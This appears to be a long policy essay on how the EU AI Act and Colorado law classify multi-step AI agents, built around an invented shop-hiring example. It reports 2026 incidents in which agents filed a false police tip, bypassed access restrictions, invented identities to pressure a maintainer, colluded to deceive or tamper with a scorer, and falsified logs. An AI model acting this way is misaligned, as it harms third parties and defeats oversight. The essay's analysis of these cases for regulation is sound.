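# How to regulate AI agents that take multi-step actions across many services

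## What is a multi-step AI agent, and how do AI laws sort systems?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and outside services, with limited human direction. The user states the result they want, and the agent works out the steps, carries them out on websites and in software that other people run, and tries something else when a step fails. Companies sell agents as chat assistants, as web browsers that click and type for their users, and as office software for jobs such as processing invoices. By mid-2025, 62% of the 1,993 companies in a McKinsey survey were at least experimenting with agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure with a warning about hype.

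Most AI laws divide AI systems into classes, usually by what a system is for or how much harm it could do, and attach duties to each class. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024. Legislators wrote it before agents came into wide use, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

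### The loop an agent runs

Most agents run on a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Nearly all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini family of models. On its own, such a model takes in text or images and produces an answer, but it cannot send an email. An agent adds an orchestration layer, software that plans the agent's steps and passes work between models, tools and other agents. A tool can be anything this software can operate, such as a search engine, calendar, mailbox or payment service.

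The agent then works in a loop. It receives a goal and breaks it into smaller tasks. For the first task, the model produces a tool call, which is a structured request such as a calendar search for free afternoons, and the orchestration layer sends it to the right service. The service returns a result, such as a list of dates or an error message. That result becomes part of the model's next input, and the model uses it to revise the plan and produce the next tool call. The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, hits a limit on time or money, or hands the task back to a person.

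*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that build agents, describes the same loop as five functions. An agent plans, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself (by sending a message or editing a database, for example), and adapts to the results. The guide treats tool calling as the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model. How much approval an agent needs depends on its design. Some products require the user to confirm every action, while others run unattended from start to finish.

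A chatbot answers single requests. If someone asks it for a job advert, it returns the text, and that person decides whether to use it, corrects it and posts it. An agent posts the advert itself. Staufer and colleagues point out that an agent can therefore cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output. To count as an agent in their index, a product had to be able to make changes on a computer and choose its own tools. Internet access alone does not make a product an agent, since a chatbot with web search mostly finds pages and summarises them.

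### Where the definition comes from

Computer scientists have argued about the word "agent" for decades. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which seems to include thermostats. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues is much closer to current products. It requires actions that consistently contribute to a goal over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance.

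Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat agency as a matter of degree along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how far the system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality. A driverless taxi, a program that plays the board game Go, and a language model with tools each get a profile on these dimensions, which is useful for comparing systems. Deciding what counts as an agent also requires a cut-off, and Staufer and colleagues needed one to choose products for their index. They replaced efficacy with direct interaction with the environment and required a product to meet all four conditions. It had to do most of a task independently, though it could turn to its user for critical decisions. It had to accept a high-level instruction and make at least three tool calls without step-by-step guidance. It also had to handle vague instructions and new tasks. The researchers chose the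 threshold of three for practical reasons, and no law uses it.

EU law does not define "AI agent". The European Commission's guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes that the term "is not legally defined" and that people use it for different kinds of product. The Commission considers the Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model enough to cover agents, although it describes its thinking on them as "only preliminary at this stage".

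The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system, designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy", that infers from its input how to generate outputs which "can influence physical or virtual environments". Nannini and colleagues find that an agent satisfies every element of this definition. The Act doesn't define agents separately, and they take this omission to be deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their internal design so that legislators need not rewrite it each time the technology changes. The Act therefore covers agents, but which class an agent belongs to remains open.

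### The hiring example

One invented case will serve for the rest of the discussion. The owner of a small shop uses a general assistant, the kind of product people also use to plan holidays or answer letters. The owner has connected it to a mailbox, a calendar and a payment card, and it can use the web. These make up its action space, the set of tools, data and services an agent is able to use. The owner tells it to find and take on a part-time worker, and goes back to serving customers. The agent then does the following:

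1. It reads the owner's email and calendar to work out which shifts need cover and what the shop has paid before.
2. It opens an account in the shop's name at a job site.
3. It writes an advert and posts it there.
4. It writes to the people who apply, answers their questions and proposes times for interviews.
5. It ranks the applicants.
6. It finds that the job site has blocked its account pending a check, and looks for another route.
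7. It signs the shop up to a payroll service and, once the new worker has started, pays the first wages.

This list includes every part of the loop, and the sixth step shows the last part most clearly. The agent receives the block as another result and revises its plan. "Another route" could mean asking the owner to complete the check, trying a different job site, or using a second account on the same one. The owner's instruction did not cover this choice.

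Several of the steps also affect people who never chose to deal with an agent, such as the applicants and the job site's staff. Some are irreversible actions, which nobody can undo with reasonable effort or expense, such as completing a payment or sending a rejection that the applicant has already read. Posting the advert is reversible because the owner can take it down.

There are also specialised recruitment agents, which Nannini and colleagues say typically screen CVs, rank candidates, book interviews and draft rejections. The shop owner's assistant does many of the same things, but its maker sells it as a general-purpose AI system, meaning a finished product that is built on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes.

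### Two ways of sorting

The more common approach sorts AI systems by sector or use. The EU AI Act does this in Annex III, which lists high-risk uses in eight areas. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement among these areas. A use in one of them is high-risk only if it also matches a purpose the annex names for that area. In employment, for instance, the European Commission treats ranking applicants as a high-risk use but exempts a tool that only schedules interviews.

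Under this approach, a system's category depends on its intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The idea comes from product safety law, where a manufacturer says what a machine is for and the rules for that kind of machine then apply.

The other approach sorts systems by the worst damage they could plausibly do, whatever the buyer wants them for. For example, a model that can help an intruder break into a computer network has that ability no matter what business the customer is in. Rules for the most capable models generally take this approach. The EU's rules address systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. They apply to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic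 operations or designated by the Commission.

The AI Act uses both approaches, at different layers. When one company builds an agent on another company's model, as Nannini and colleagues explain, the model falls under the rules for general-purpose models, and the agent, as an AI system, falls under the rules for its use. In the hiring example, the model's developer could thus owe duties because of what the model can do, while the duties attached to the assistant would depend on what its maker intends it for.

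### The Act's tiers and roles

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out the Act's four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The second level is high-risk systems, which companies may sell only if the systems meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and pass a conformity assessment, the procedure that demonstrates compliance. A system counts as high-risk either through Annex III or because it is, or serves as a safety component of, a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. The third level is limited risk, where the rules mainly require that people know when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at generated content. All other systems are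 minimal risk, and the Act places almost no requirements on them.

Not all of this applies yet. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on systems that generate child abuse material or sexual imagery of people without their consent, took effect in December 2026. The transparency duties began to apply in August 2026, though some products already on the market had until December to mark generated content. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

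The Act divides its duties mainly between two roles. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The law firm Freshfields notes that most of the duties, including risk management, conformity assessment and extensive documentation, fall on providers. In the hiring example, the company that sells the assistant is the system's provider, the company that trained the underlying model (possibly the same one) is the model's provider, and the shop owner is the deployer. A parent who told the same assistant to find a babysitter would probably not be a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional activity.

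### Why a law sorts at all

A legislature could impose the same duties on every AI system without sorting them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to its 2021 proposal compares several options, ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI, regardless of risk. The Commission chose binding rules for high-risk systems only, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

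The Commission limited the strictest requirements to high-risk systems in large part because of cost. Testing, documentation and assessment cost money before a product earns any, and a business that uses a high-risk system must keep paying staff to oversee it. The Commission argued that confining these burdens to systems likely to threaten safety or fundamental rights would minimize compliance costs and avoid slowing the uptake of AI through higher prices. It also expected supervision to work better with fewer systems to supervise. Its public consultation drew 1,215 contributions, and most respondents preferred a risk-based framework to blanket regulation. By the Commission's argument, software that suggests a window display for the shop should not have to go through the procedure meant for software that decides who gets a job.

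The other reason for sorting by intended purpose is predictability. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to complete the conformity assessment before the system reaches the market, so the provider must know beforehand that its system is high-risk. It can know this because it writes the description on which the classification is based. While still designing the product, it can read Annex III, estimate what compliance will cost, and decide whether to go ahead or build something narrower. The memorandum lists legal certainty, as a condition for investment, among the proposal's main objectives.

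The shop owner's assistant must either fit into a scheme of this kind or come under rules built on some other basis. In one errand it reads private mail, opens accounts, deals with strangers, ranks them for a job and moves money, all through several companies' services. How should the law regulate AI agents that take multi-step actions across many services?

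## What have agents done when working across many services?

Most of what agents do is routine, and about half of it is programming. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that the company's customers' agents made in late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy limits kept the researchers from inspecting the calls by hand, so they had Claude label each one by field, risk and degree of human involvement. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and online retail each made up a few percent at most. An errand like the shop owner's was therefore unusual, at least among agents that run on Claude.

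### How much people leave to agents

Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of an email to a customer. The share is low partly because the researchers counted every call separately. A coding agent may edit files hundreds of times in one job, so long programming jobs weigh heavily in the sample. An agent that mostly writes to job applicants would probably have a much higher share. Even at 0.8%, a task of 300 calls would include two or three irreversible ones on average.

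A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and nobody was visibly supervising the other 27%. The true share of unsupervised calls could be higher, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none and almost never made the opposite mistake. It could also be lower, because a customer's staff may check the work afterwards, where Anthropic cannot see it. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds.

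People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, new users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that they have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That works well for code, which a programmer can test before release, but it would work less well for the shop owner, who cannot take back a rejection email after the applicant has read it.

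The median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 sessions, running to April 2026, and reported that Claude Code users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

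All of these figures come from one developer's models. Staufer and colleagues looked across developers and recorded legal, technical and safety information about each of 30 products, including how it interacts with other services. They chose widely used products and studied them in depth, so their index describes what is on sale, but it cannot show what share of use each field accounts for. They also note that it is not yet clear where people deploy the most influential agents.

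Models can handle longer jobs than most people give them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic's study of autonomy cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reports that capabilities were still improving rapidly in November 2026 and becoming harder to measure, so newer models can probably manage longer tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.5 comes from an idealised setting, where no human takes part and mistakes have no real consequences, so it does not mean that an agent could run a shop's recruitment unattended for five hours. A model that fails half the time would also be too unreliable to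 pay wages. Still, the gap between what models can finish and what people let them do suggests that agents could get much more freedom without further technical advances.

### A shop that lost money

Some failures involve no misconduct. In Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They told it to stock popular products and make a profit. It could search the web, set prices, and exchange messages with customers and the people who restocked the shelves. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to staff who asked. For a time, it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.

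The people affected were Anthropic's own staff and the two companies that ran the shop. They were following the experiment, so they noticed the mistakes within the month, and the losses were small. The model is now several generations old, so the episode is a poor guide to how well a current agent would run a shop. But the invented payment account shows how an agent can cause a loss during a lawful task, even when nobody is trying to misuse it. The assistant in the hiring example, which pays wages, could make the same kind of mistake with a worker's bank details.

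### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about a killing listed there, although it had none. The police never received the tip but later found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

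Philadelphia police were unaware of the false homicide tip until Anthropic told them about it, and only then did they look for it. *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026) dates that notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip was submitted. In a statement carried by Fortune, the department said, "Unsolved cases involve real victims, grieving families", and called on technology companies to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

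Nobody had asked the model to send the police a tip. Its instruction was open-ended, and it took an action that someone else would have had to deal with if the spam filter had let the message through. Agents that write to third parties will often work from instructions this loose. The shop owner's instruction to find and hire a part-time worker doesn't specify whom the assistant may write to or what it may tell them about the shop.

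### Working round a restriction

The tip became public together with a wider set of cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, sorts them into four groups. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, reached data that the owner had restricted with a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on its web-reading tool. In one case, it submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before submission.

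Anthropic calls most of this conduct "persistence", meaning that Claude, when it cannot complete a task as given, "works around a restriction instead ...". The assistant in the hiring example faces the same choice at the sixth step, when the job site blocks its account. In Anthropic's cases, website owners had set some of the restrictions, such as a fee or an access token, to control who could have their data. The company running the agent had set others, which limited Claude's own tool. Claude worked around both kinds. A law that only required agents to respect the terms of outside websites would not cover the second.

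The affected organisations included federal, state and local US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Outsiders have little information to check that judgment, and the Philadelphia case shows that a site's owner can go a long time without noticing anything. The company said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

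Anthropic's cases come from its internal use of Claude as well as from evaluations, so artificial test conditions cannot explain all of the conduct. That explanation is more plausible in the next case.

### Invented people

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, tests how new models could help attackers. In July 2026, it asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

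In the most serious run, Mythos 5 ignored the simulated network and targeted a real open-source project, meaning software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It submitted a change that contained malicious code. A maintainer, the volunteer or employee who looks after the project, has to approve such changes. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake online identities and used them to pressure one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to other people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run the code.

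The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and went on for up to three days before anyone noticed. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff saw unusual data transfers leaving a test system, and the institute ended every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had nothing in place to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

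*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) stresses that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block help with hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Each of these conditions makes the test weaker evidence of how a product that a shop owner could buy would behave. With the filters on, the malicious code might never have left the test system. It is less clear that they would have stopped the agent from inventing people to agree with it, which takes no technical skill. The faulty instructions cannot explain every case, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

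*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model had believed that everyone it dealt with was part of the simulation. The researchers reran the situation in simulated copies of the evaluation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. A mistaken belief about being in a test is thus at best a partial excuse, and a regulator could not rely on an agent's stated reasons to find out why it acted. Whether an agent acted on such a mistake matters in practice, according to AISI's October follow-up (2026), because people increasingly use models for long tasks without supervision.

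The agents in this test were supposed to work separately, but one left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them.

### Seven hundred agents at once

Two weeks earlier, the same thing had happened on a much larger scale at OpenAI. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks each agent to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The report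 also found that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models.

The trouble began with tasks that the benchmark's makers had unintentionally made impossible by including weaknesses that nobody could exploit. Agents given these tasks looked for a way to cheat, and soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how an agent had obtained its flag, although as far as METR could tell there was no such check. So they began joint projects to deceive the scorer or tamper with it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI at first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions, but METR later concluded that they seemed mainly to want information about how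 the scorer worked.

The agents divided up the work. One acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, around 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the rest. Agents also joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assignment.

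Laws that assess one system at a time are poorly suited to this kind of cooperation. The group reached milestones that METR judged no agent could have reached alone, so a test of a single agent would have understated what the 700 could do together. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the model that mainly drove the incident was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Rules that take effect when a product reaches the market would not have applied to it, even though it attacked an outside company.

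The activity lasted for days. The main message board opened on 8 July, the attack began on 11 July, and traffic fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not establish. The agents also studied how to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had made the log show a different command from the one it had run, in some places and always on a small scale. Even a small rate of falsification matters because investigators usually reconstruct incidents from such logs.

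METR's account comes closest to an outside investigation among these cases, but it still depended on OpenAI, the company under investigation. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which they estimate was worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and could remove any non-public information from the text. METR says it mentioned every important redaction. It also admits that, while drafting, it considered whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but it stands by its conclusions. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts to cover, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

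### How often this happens

None of these cases gives a rate that would apply to agents in everyday use. AISI's test comes closest, because AISI also reported the harmless runs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. These large differences suggest that a single figure for all agents would mean little. The samples are also small, and every run used a difficult hacking task with the filters off.

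*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A mostly automated search of about 481 million transcripts found these four incidents and no others as serious. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful incident rate, because many of the transcripts may have given the model no opportunity to access anyone else's systems. The search covered many kinds of training and test records, and only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access for Claude to review them in a second pass.

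The same search shows how easily a developer can overlook an incident in its own records. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. It found a fourth only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. In that incident, which dated from January 2026, a model had entered a real organisation's systems. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. According to the same report, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

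AISI sees no clear indication of conduct like that of Mythos 5 outside testing. This is somewhat reassuring, but developers can see much less of ordinary use than of their own tests. A developer can search the full transcripts of its evaluations, but when a customer builds an agent on its model, the developer may see only separate requests. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to join these into a record of what one agent did from start to finish. The job site, the mail provider and the payroll service in the hiring example would each see even less. If the shop owner's assistant opened a second account after the job site blocked the first, it would look like a new customer to the job site, and the model's developer would see only a request to fill in a form.

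## Why is it hard to classify an agent by sector or intended use?

Under the EU AI Act, a provider classifies its system before release, based on the use the provider intends. The shop owner's assistant gets its task later, from someone the provider doesn't know, and then works out most of the steps itself. This makes it hard to apply nearly every stage of Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk.

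The most detailed official reading of Article 6 is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the compliance vendor Secure Privacy expects the national authorities that enforce the Act to start from them. The Commission took comments until 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, so details may still change.

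### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6(1) covers regulated products and their safety components, but only if EU safety law also requires an outside body to assess the product. Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent that suggests diagnoses from patient data can qualify because it may count as a medical device. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the AI Act defines "safety component" independently of the product laws. Article 6(1) does not cover the shop owner's assistant because it has no safety function and is not a regulated product of this kind.

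Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, a list the European Commission treats as exhaustive. A use missing from the list is not high-risk by this route, however much damage it could do, unless the Commission amends the annex. Point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, including by targeting job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The Commission reads this point broadly. It considers recruitment to run from the search for possible applicants until the parties conclude a contract. It counts an evaluation even when a person makes the final choice, provided the system appreciably influences that choice.

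### The exemptions, and how profiling cancels them

Article 6(3) lets some of these systems out again. A provider can exempt a system that Annex III would otherwise catch if the system is intended to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
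- prepare for an assessment.

The reasoning is that such a system does not materially influence the outcome. The European Commission wants providers to read the four conditions narrowly, and its examples show which software it would exclude. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for counts as a procedural task, but scoring documents or labelling them "useful" and "less useful" does not. A tool that gives an official the relevant legal provisions is preparatory, but one that recommends a result in the case is not.

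A system that profiles people cannot use any of the exemptions. The Act takes the term from EU data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or their performance at work. The Commission gives the example of a tool that checks whether a company's recruiters are departing from past hiring patterns. Such a tool could normally use the third exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

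Providers judge all this for themselves. A provider that claims an exemption must write down its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database. An authority can later overrule the provider, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to escape the rules.

### The hiring example, step by step

Suppose each step of the hiring example were a separate product, sold to employers for that step alone. The table gives the probable class of each product, following the European Commission's draft where it has a matching example.

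| Step | Probable class | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the owner's email and calendar | Not high-risk | Searching a firm's own records is at most preparatory |
| 2. Open an account at a job site | Not high-risk | Annex III has no such use |
| 3. Write and post the advert | Depends | Exempt if the owner supplies the tasks and qualifications; high-risk if the system works out the qualifications |
| 4. Answer applicants and propose interview times | Not high-risk | Scheduling is a narrow procedural task, as long as the system does not assess the replies |
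| 5. Rank the applicants | High-risk | This evaluates candidates, and profiling rules out an exemption |
| 6. Look for a way round the block | Not high-risk | Annex III has no such use |
| 7. Sign up for payroll and pay wages | Not high-risk | Paying an agreed wage does not change the terms of employment |

The third row is surprising because, on the Commission's reading, the assistant's work may have counted as high-risk before anyone had applied. The owner said only to find and take on a part-time worker, so the assistant had to decide what the advert should ask for, and it used old emails to do so. The Commission warns that job descriptions based on past recruitment can carry old biases forward, since the stated requirements strongly affect who succeeds. Posting the advert adds no further reason to classify the work as high-risk, because an advert that every visitor to a job site can see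 is not targeted.

The last row also has a limit. Point 4(b) of Annex III covers decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship, including pay and working time. It would cover an assistant that set the new worker's wage or substantially changed their regular hours, but not one that sent the agreed sum to the wrong bank account, even though that mistake might matter more to the worker.

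Annex III also has no entry for most of what went wrong in the real incidents of 2026, such as sending the police a false tip, inventing people to pressure a software maintainer, or getting round a website's access controls. An agent could do all three and still not be classed as high-risk, as long as nobody had intended it for a listed use.

An agent's risk class also depends on whom it works for. The Commission places tools that help candidates tailor their CVs or find suitable vacancies outside Annex III, because the candidate controls them and they take no part in the employer's selection. A job seeker's assistant and the shop owner's could therefore run on the same model, use the same job site and message each other, but only the owner's would be high-risk. A consumer's agent can also be high-risk. The Commission's examples include a platform that ranks self-employed workers for consumers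 who need help with a task. By the same reasoning, an assistant sold for ranking babysitters would probably be high-risk, even though the parent using it would have none of a deployer's duties.

### One product that does all seven

The shop owner's assistant is a single product, so one high-risk use puts all of it in the high-risk class. A maker might try to avoid this by using one agent to read applications, another to score them and a third to write the rejections. Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft guidelines is meant to prevent that by treating several AI systems as one when together they materially influence a decision about an individual. This expressly includes agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The maker could not claim an exemption for the reading agent as a mere sorter of documents if the scoring agent relied on its output.

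Under paragraph 76, procedural or preparatory functions can still be exempt if they are genuinely separable and do not structure or feed the outputs that influence an individual case. An agent that books interviews from a list the owner has drawn up might qualify. An agent that decides which emails count as applications probably would not, because an applicant whose email it missed would never be ranked.

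Paragraph 90 of the draft is harder to reconcile with this exception. It denies the exemptions to a system that belongs to "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", and it omits the condition that the linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Read literally, the interview-booking agent would lose its exemption because it belongs to a larger agentic system. This may be only a drafting error, since the paragraph also refers back to paragraph 72, which is about a different subject. The wording still matters because almost every component of an agent is connected to others.

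The draft is even less helpful on services that an agent finds for itself. The job site may have its own AI system for matching candidates to vacancies, and the assistant may decide to use it halfway through the errand. Paragraph 75 refers to components that someone has configured for a high-risk use, but nobody configured this combination in advance. The assistant and the matching system belong to companies that may never have dealt with each other.

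Putting a person in charge does not change the class either. Under paragraph 70, the class depends only on the intended purpose, which human involvement does not alter. The assistant would be just as high-risk if the owner had to approve the ranking before anyone received a rejection. Supervision counts only as evidence for an exemption, for instance to show that a task really is preparatory. This is sensible for ranking, since people often follow a ranking they have the power to change. But the Act's human oversight requirement applies to high-risk systems, so an agent that never ranks anyone can pay out a shop's money unattended without breaching it.

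### What did the provider intend?

Unlike a company that sells its product for hiring, the maker of a general assistant may never mention hiring. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it, from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which falls outside that purpose but which the provider should expect. Foreseeable misuse matters when the provider of a high-risk system assesses its risks, but it does not make a system high-risk. The risk class of the shop owner's assistant therefore depends on whether hiring is one of its purposes or a misuse of it. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it is unsettled whether the provider's own description is decisive or authorities may look at how people actually use the product.

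Paragraph 12 of the draft explains much of the difficulty. If a provider presents its system as broadly usable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the provider's examples or marketing promote the uses it disclaims.

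Three companies could sell identical assistants that fall into different risk classes because of how each company describes its product. The first advertises its assistant as able to handle anything a small business needs and doesn't mention hiring, so the assistant is high-risk. The second uses the same slogan but bans recruitment in its terms of service. Its assistant is probably high-risk too, because the slogan contradicts the ban. The third describes its assistant as a tool for letters, bookings and purchases, and states in its manual, advertising and contracts that customers must not use it to assess job applicants. That assistant is not high-risk. A shop owner who uses it to assess applicants anyway changes its purpose, and may then take on the provider's duties.

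Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the draft as "much-needed clarity", but paragraph 12 arguably goes too far. Nearly any general assistant can rank applicants, mark an essay or judge whether a borrower will repay, and Annex III covers all of these. Most general assistants would therefore be high-risk by default, including those whose customers only want help with their letters. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's purpose in creating a high-risk class, which was to confine costly duties to a limited number of systems.

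The opposite complaint, that paragraph 12 is too easy to escape, seems more serious for agents. It calls for clear and consistent descriptions but does not require the provider to make the excluded use impossible. With a chatbot, a warning may be enough, because the user has to ask for a ranking and can be told not to. But the shop owner asked only for a worker, and the assistant ranked the applicants because that was a sensible way to find one. A manual cannot prevent a step that the user did not choose, so a provider that wants its exclusion to be true must also build the assistant to refuse that step. Nannini and colleagues come close to this view. They advise companies whose agent platforms serve many purposes to restrict the purpose both contractually and technically, or else to design for the most demanding class of use that the company can foresee.

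### A test based on what the system does

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, instead defines a high-risk system as one that, when deployed, makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making one. The bill listed the fields where such decisions arise, including employment, education, lending, housing, health care and insurance. The legislature revised the law before it took effect and in 2025 delayed its start from February to June 2026, so the original bill is a guide to the law's design but not to companies' current duties in Colorado.

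Under the 2024 design, the assistant's classification would depend on its role in the decision. It would be high-risk once its ranking was a substantial factor in who got the job, and a careful manual would not change that. This closes the loophole in paragraph 12 but makes classification less predictable, because a developer may not learn that its product is high-risk until a customer uses it for such a decision. Intended use also still mattered for small deployers. The bill relieved those with fewer than 50 employees of several duties, on conditions that included keeping to the uses the developer had disclosed.

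Colorado's list of fields leaves much the same gap as Annex III. Neither the assistant's second account at the job site nor a payment to the wrong person involves a decision about anyone's employment, housing or credit.

### Does the Act fail, or only the product?

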